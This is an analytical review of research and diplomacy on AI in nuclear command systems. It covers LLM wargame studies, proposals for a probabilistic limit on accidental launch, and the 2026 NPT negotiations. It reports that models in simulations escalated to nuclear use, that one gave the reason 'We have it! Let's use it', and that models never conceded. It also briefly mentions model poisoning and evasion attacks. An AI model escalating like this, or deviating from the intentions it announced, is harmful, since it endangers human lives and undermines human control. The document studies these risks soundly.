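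All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Every model's average score was higher at the end than at the beginning, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in about 0.2% of their actions or less. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without training in safety or in following instructions, chose them in about 7% of its actions, and once gave as its reason for a strike "We have it! Let's use it." The difference supports Saltini's guess that developers could train much of the behaviour away, but it doesn't settle her other worry, which is what a trained model would do in a situation unlike its training.

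Those models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which have since been superseded too. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

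In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when it was losing. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level, and how often it badly underestimated its opponent's next move.

| Model | Tactical use or above | Strategic threat or above | Strategic nuclear war | Forecasts far too low |
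|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 11% |

A rule about accidents inflates these figures. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or higher, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. For example, a model that chose to move tactical weapons forward could end up firing one. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into strategic nuclear war. Payne reports what happened in those two games, but his totals still count both wars against GPT-5.2.

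The tactical use category covers everything above a certain point on the scale, including two threats against cities in which no weapon is fired. Claude's most common extreme move was one of these threats, and its output in one game said the move would stay "below actual nuclear use". The headline figure may therefore overstate nuclear use in some of the 20 games.

The design also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and every game had a winner. In one scenario, both players were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". People might also have escalated under those instructions, but no humans played the game for comparison. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

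Even with these objections, GPT-5.2 looked restrained in some scenarios and became aggressive in others. It reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of other parts of the scenario, because some of the deadline scenarios also threatened the player with annihilation.

### From leader to adviser

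Governments are much more likely to use a language model as an adviser than as a commander. Rivera and colleagues consider the adviser's role safer, but warn that officials may come to carry out the model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice give the model control.

A simulation in which models play leaders can show what a model would tend to recommend and what changes its recommendations. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a staff officer who mentions in a prompt that time is running out might get a more aggressive recommendation without knowing why. The simulation can't show whether a president would follow that recommendation. It also has models play against each other, so each aggressive move meets an opponent that may be just as aggressive, whereas a model advising a real leader would usually face a human government.

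The models' forecasts are better evidence of how they would perform as advisers than their launches are, because an adviser's job includes predicting what the other side will do next. The forecasts were usually fairly close, but some were seriously wrong. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. Human analysts make this mistake too, and some of the models' wrong forecasts may have been due to accidents that nobody could have predicted. A fair test would give the same crisis to teams of officials, some with a model's advice and some with a human analyst's, and compare their decisions.

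### Old vulnerabilities and human decisions

Kunertova argues that military AI changes the consequences of a cyber attack once commanders depend on the system, but doesn't create new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The experts she consulted thought people were the most vulnerable part of military AI, because of phishing, manipulation, bias and the loss of skills. The attacks they considered most likely included blinding sensors, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers, none of which requires a sophisticated attack on a neural network.

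This usefully corrects Saltini's claim that AI systems are vulnerable in ways traditional platforms are not. If most of the danger is familiar, many of the remedies are too, such as backup communications and varied sources of early warning. But a poisoned model is still harder to deal with than ordinary tampered software, and Kunertova concedes that AI's opacity makes interference harder to detect.

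She also concludes that AI doesn't lower the nuclear threshold. Her evidence is a workshop in Washington, where experts discussed responses to an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, and thought the least likely response was a nuclear weapon designed to knock out electronics. They cared about the target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not the attacker had used AI. That is good evidence against the idea that leaders would use nuclear weapons just because an enemy used AI. However, the participants knew what had happened in their scenario, so the workshop didn't test Saltini's worry that leaders could misjudge the target, the damage or the casualties because their sensors are wrong.

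Singer objects on political grounds, arguing that leaders are too confident in themselves to hand the nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though a government might well keep such a project off a public list. He also misstates Payne's result, writing that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", when the figure is a share of games, not decisions.

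Singer is probably right that leaders will keep control of the decision, which makes simulations that put a model in command less relevant to policy. This leaves Saltini's argument largely intact, because humans make the decisions throughout it. Participants in her tabletop exercises trusted AI most when it agreed with them, so advice that contradicts a leader is not the main danger either. Singer also thinks AI makes miscalculation more likely, and reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. These cases are better evidence than anything in Saltini's commentary that false material can reach the leaders of nuclear states, although it reached them through social media rather than a hacked sensor.

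The two disagree more sharply about what to do. Singer dismisses "purely symbolic measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons" and would rather limit hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences. By his account, they cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a glide weapon, however. Saltini still wants AI kept out of critical NC3 functions. For conventional forces, she asks governments to measure how a cyber attack on each system could affect the others, to keep humans in control and to spend more on defence. Her argument implies that a moratorium confined to NC3 would miss much of the danger. Extra time would help leaders check a false alarm whatever its source, but less so if every sensor they checked drew on the same corrupted data.

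## From human control to a numerical limit on accidental launch

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Three weeks later, Saltini and Pan argued that such promises do little to prevent an accident. They want nuclear powers to agree as well on a maximum probability of accidental launch. (Yanliang Pan is a research associate at CNS who works on AI and nuclear energy.)

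They argue that human control protects no one if the human has bad information or no time. An error can spread unnoticed through several connected systems before a person sees the result. Software may also work faster than anyone can supervise it, and operators may trust it too much or too little. Saltini gives an example from conventional warfare in her February 2025 brief. The people who oversaw Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected Hamas operatives, reportedly served as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions. A government could run its nuclear warning system this way and still keep its promise of human control.

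### The lesson from reactors

Saltini and Pan take their alternative from the regulation of nuclear power. Early American regulators mostly told reactor builders what to install, such as redundant safety features against certain accidents, without considering how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated those likelihoods using probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the chains of failure that could end in an accident. The method uses event trees, which start with something going wrong and branch on whether each safeguard works, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

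The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research on these methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 it had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen on average less than once in a million years of reactor operation. It also moved towards rules that specify a result and leave the method open. The commission explains this with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it. Saltini and Pan think rules of this kind suit AI because nuclear powers will use it in different ways and rules written for one generation of models soon go out of date.

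They suggest that states first adopt the general goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set a measurable one, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They don't explain how they chose this figure. It is only ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, though a nuclear war could kill far more people than a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met this limit, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere over a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

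The general goal and the number can also conflict. If a country's present risk is 1 in 1,000 per year and AI lowers it to 1 in 10,000, the country is safer but still far over the limit. If the present risk is 1 in 100 million and AI raises it to 1 in 20 million, the country meets the limit even though AI has made an accidental launch five times more likely.

### A worked event tree

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree for a hallucinated threat but put no numbers in it, so the numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an AI warning system reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. Automatic checks fail to catch 1 in 100 of these reports, and human operators who look at the source data miss 1 in 10 of those that get through. The chance that a false report gets past both in a given year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the limit.

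If the operators have come to trust the machine and miss half of the false reports that reach them, the figure rises fivefold to 1 in 2,000, even though a person still checks every alarm. This is the best argument in the article, because both cases would satisfy a promise of human control.

The tree stops when the false data has passed every check and someone has drawn up strike recommendations from it, so a leader would still have to order the launch. To bring the first example within the limit, leaders would have to reject such a warning at least 999 times in 1,000. That example covers only one kind of initial failure, whereas Saltini and Pan's limit applies to the total risk from all of them. If the total is too high, the state must either remove some of the AI or strengthen the checks.

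### Whether anyone could measure the risk

Multiplying the three numbers gives the right answer only if 1 in 10 is the operators' failure rate for false reports that have passed the automatic checks. Those are the most convincing false reports, so operators would probably do worse with them than in ordinary drills. A single cause can also defeat both checks. Suppose that in 1 false report in 100, every check relies on the same corrupted data. This adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the original total, and better operator training wouldn't reduce it. Saltini and Pan want states to keep "defense-in-depth", meaning layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together, but someone has to show that the layers are separate.

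There is also very little data for estimating the risk of an accidental launch. Reactor engineers haven't seen enough large accidents to confirm their benchmark directly either, but they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. Engineers could similarly count an AI model's false alarms in peacetime, but they couldn't measure how often officers would fail to recognize one in a nuclear crisis, with minutes to decide. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces at the time, himself called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models". Unlike a worn valve, a model may also fail because of an evasion attack, in which case its past failure rate is of little use in predicting the next failure.

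No operating record could confirm that a system's yearly risk of accidental launch is as low as 1 in 10,000,000. If a system has run for some number of years without an accident, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its yearly risk is below about 3 divided by that number. Confirming the lower risk would therefore take around 30 million years without an accidental launch, with the system unchanged throughout. The 81 years without one since 1945 rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 4%.

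Saltini and Pan anticipate some of this, acknowledging that probabilistic risk assessment handles human and organisational failings poorly and that it may prove "infeasible to confidently quantify the risks". They also accept that even the lowest achievable risk might be too high for humanity. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would expose how inadequate a promise of human control is. That is fair if governments treat the result as a warning. But a ministry that wanted to install a system could adjust its guesses until the total fell below the limit, and a precise number might reassure people more than the promise did.

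Comparing a new AI model with the warning software it replaces would be easier than estimating the absolute risk of an accidental launch. If all the later checks stayed the same, the unknown chances of those checks failing would cancel out, and officials would need to know only which system raises more false alarms. They could then test the article's general goal, that AI should not add to the risk, without the numerical limit. The comparison would be misleading if operators trusted the new model more than the old software, so it would have to include how operators respond to each system.

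### What became of the moratorium

The article lists the exclusion of "certain types of frontier AI systems" among the commitments that create a false sense of security. Saltini had asked for such an exclusion in 2023, but the article doesn't mention the moratorium she proposed or explain why her position changed. The new position makes sense because a state could ban neural networks from NC3 and still have a dangerous system. She and Pan write that states are responsible for preventing accidents whether they use "floppy disks or frontier AI".

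Whether Saltini has really given up the moratorium depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a state may install a model only after showing that the risk is below the limit, large models will stay out for a long time, because nobody can show that. This is close to the 2023 moratorium. If a state may install a model until someone shows that the risk is above the limit, almost nothing is ruled out. Saltini and Pan don't say which they mean.

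In her 2025 brief, Saltini also calls for thresholds and doesn't recommend a moratorium. She would base the thresholds on three factors: the model's characteristics and limitations, where it operates in or alongside NC3, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. A black-box vision model with nothing to check its output would be high-risk in early warning. The same model could be beneficial if engineers had largely dealt with its hallucinations and cyber weaknesses and a separate system backed it up. This approach gives more weight to the safeguards around the model than her 2023 grading scheme did.

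The brief's "critical threshold" is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Taken literally, this contradicts the article, which accepts a small chance of catastrophe. It makes more sense as a design rule that no failure of AI may be enough on its own to cause a launch. Engineers could check this without knowing how often the model fails, by assuming it has failed in the worst possible way and seeing whether the remaining safeguards would stop the launch. In the Taipei scenario, they would not. The rule looks more practical than a limit of 1 in 10,000,000, though it too requires someone to find every place where the safeguards depend on the model.

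### Reporting and "fear mapping" in the NPT

In her November 2023 report, Saltini asked the P5 to use their national reports to NPT meetings to describe how they manage AI risks. She also proposed "fear mapping", in which states would tell each other what worries them about AI in nuclear forces, and a UN disarmament body would collect the answers. In 2025 she urged the European Union to draft a working paper to raise AI at the treaty's 2026 review conference.

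The UN General Assembly took up part of this agenda first. Its resolution of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, demands human control over NC3. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies implementing this and to voluntarily inform relevant forums about them. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against. China must have abstained, since Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either voted against the resolution or abstained.

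All four were unwilling to let the General Assembly make demands about their command systems, though these votes don't show that they want machines to launch their weapons. The American delegation was also hostile to international rules on AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the delegation's complaint that a separate resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime".

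The review conference took place in New York in April and May 2026. The P5 met in Casablanca beforehand, but diplomats told Liang and Flatoff that a joint statement was unlikely (*Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, 2026). Proposals for human control over NC3 had broad support at first, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea. According to Hassan Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), the second revision of the draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third, which appeared a day before the conference ended, referred only generally to discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

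Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that Russia had objected to the human-control wording as unnecessary. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip, but this may read too much into one state's objection. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia opposed the AI language in earlier drafts, and a single objection can block wording at a conference that works by consensus.

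The conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a clash over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The failure also removed a promising opening for Saltini's reporting proposal. Elbahtimy notes that the third revision would have given each of the five powers a session at review conferences where other states could question its national report. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the United States tried to save the section on the review process as a separate decision, but that Russia and China objected. The next review conference is in 2031.

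### Rand's objection

Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, had warned against bringing AI into these meetings. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024), she argues that states could tie AI to their existing quarrels, for instance by refusing to discuss command systems until they receive concessions on missiles. Vague talk, she adds, could exaggerate what AI can do and encourage an arms race. She would rather start in a separate forum, where technical experts would discuss narrow topics such as using AI to analyse satellite images for treaty verification. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, similarly argues for beginning with nuclear inspections.

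The 2026 conference partly supports this argument. The NPT was an unproductive place to discuss AI in nuclear command, but the topic doesn't seem to have done the damage Rand feared. The conference president dropped the wording on AI when it met resistance, and the talks then failed over Iran and other old disputes. Raising AI also did nothing to revive cooperation, although some who wanted it discussed had hoped it would.

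Rand's criticism applies best to fear mapping, which invites governments to list worst cases about systems they can't see. It applies much less to Saltini's later work, because a government can answer a specific technical question such as "what would stop a launch if your warning model were wrong?" in general terms without giving away secrets. Rand's own plan also has weaknesses. She models her forum on the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which by her account has still not agreed on definitions. Verification is safer to discuss partly because it leaves out the most dangerous uses, so states could spend years discussing satellite images while their militaries put AI into early warning.

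Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 for the first discussion of military AI under UN auspices. The meeting was separate from the NPT, as Rand wanted, but it covered military AI as a whole, an even broader subject than the one she thought too vague.

### Summits, a shared laboratory and the EU

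Saltini also placed hopes in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies and researchers. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a non-binding document that called for human control over all actions critical to nuclear use. The US, Britain, France and Pakistan supported it. China attended but didn't sign, although Xi endorsed a narrower promise two months later. In its review of 2025, SIPRI noted that the third summit had been postponed.

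Opponents of nuclear weapons have also resisted promises of human control. The US removed such a promise from its declaration on military AI in November 2023. American officials told Saltini in confidence that they did this to win over states that feared the wording would make nuclear use look legitimate, including some parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A numerical limit might offend those states even more, because it would set an acceptable rate of accidental nuclear launch.

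Her least likely proposal is a central laboratory where the P5 would jointly "red-team" their AI applications, or attack them to find weaknesses. No nuclear power has much reason to show its rivals what fools its warning system. A laboratory that tested unclassified stand-ins, or only developed common test methods, would be more realistic. Her report also recommends standard methods.

Saltini wants the EU to lead because no forum is devoted to AI and nuclear weapons, and because the EU passed the first comprehensive AI law. It could set up a task force before the next REAIM summit and fund research on escalation and thresholds. The research is the most useful part, since the EU can do it without anyone's permission. The EU is in a weaker position to lead diplomatically. Its AI law exempts military systems, and its only nuclear-armed member, France, voted against the General Assembly's resolution.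 The EU was an observer at the NPT conference, and the UN's summary of its closing remarks covers Ukraine, North Korea, China and nuclear safeguards but not AI.

### Washington and Beijing

Saltini and Pan propose that the US and China first agree on safety goals and study how to measure the risk, then bring in the other powers. The two governments discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. Saltini thought these talks could be ideal for discussing nuclear decisions, though she didn't know whether they would continue. In September 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice.

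Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear use. The difference matters because a false picture can come from conventional forces. But the agreement is weaker than the Lima statement because a person who approves a machine's choice without scrutiny is involved in the decision but doesn't control it. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

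Private groups have been more specific. On 16 July 2026, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which doesn't bind any government. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and for fail-safe reviews, in which each state checks whether AI could take control of its nuclear forces or manipulate them. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argues that states should repeat the reviews as the technology changes and can begin them without waiting for a treaty.

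Gryazin also says that human control should mean, at a minimum, that leaders know when an assessment comes from AI, can challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Each requirement would improve the human check in Saltini and Pan's event tree, even if nobody could quantify the improvement.
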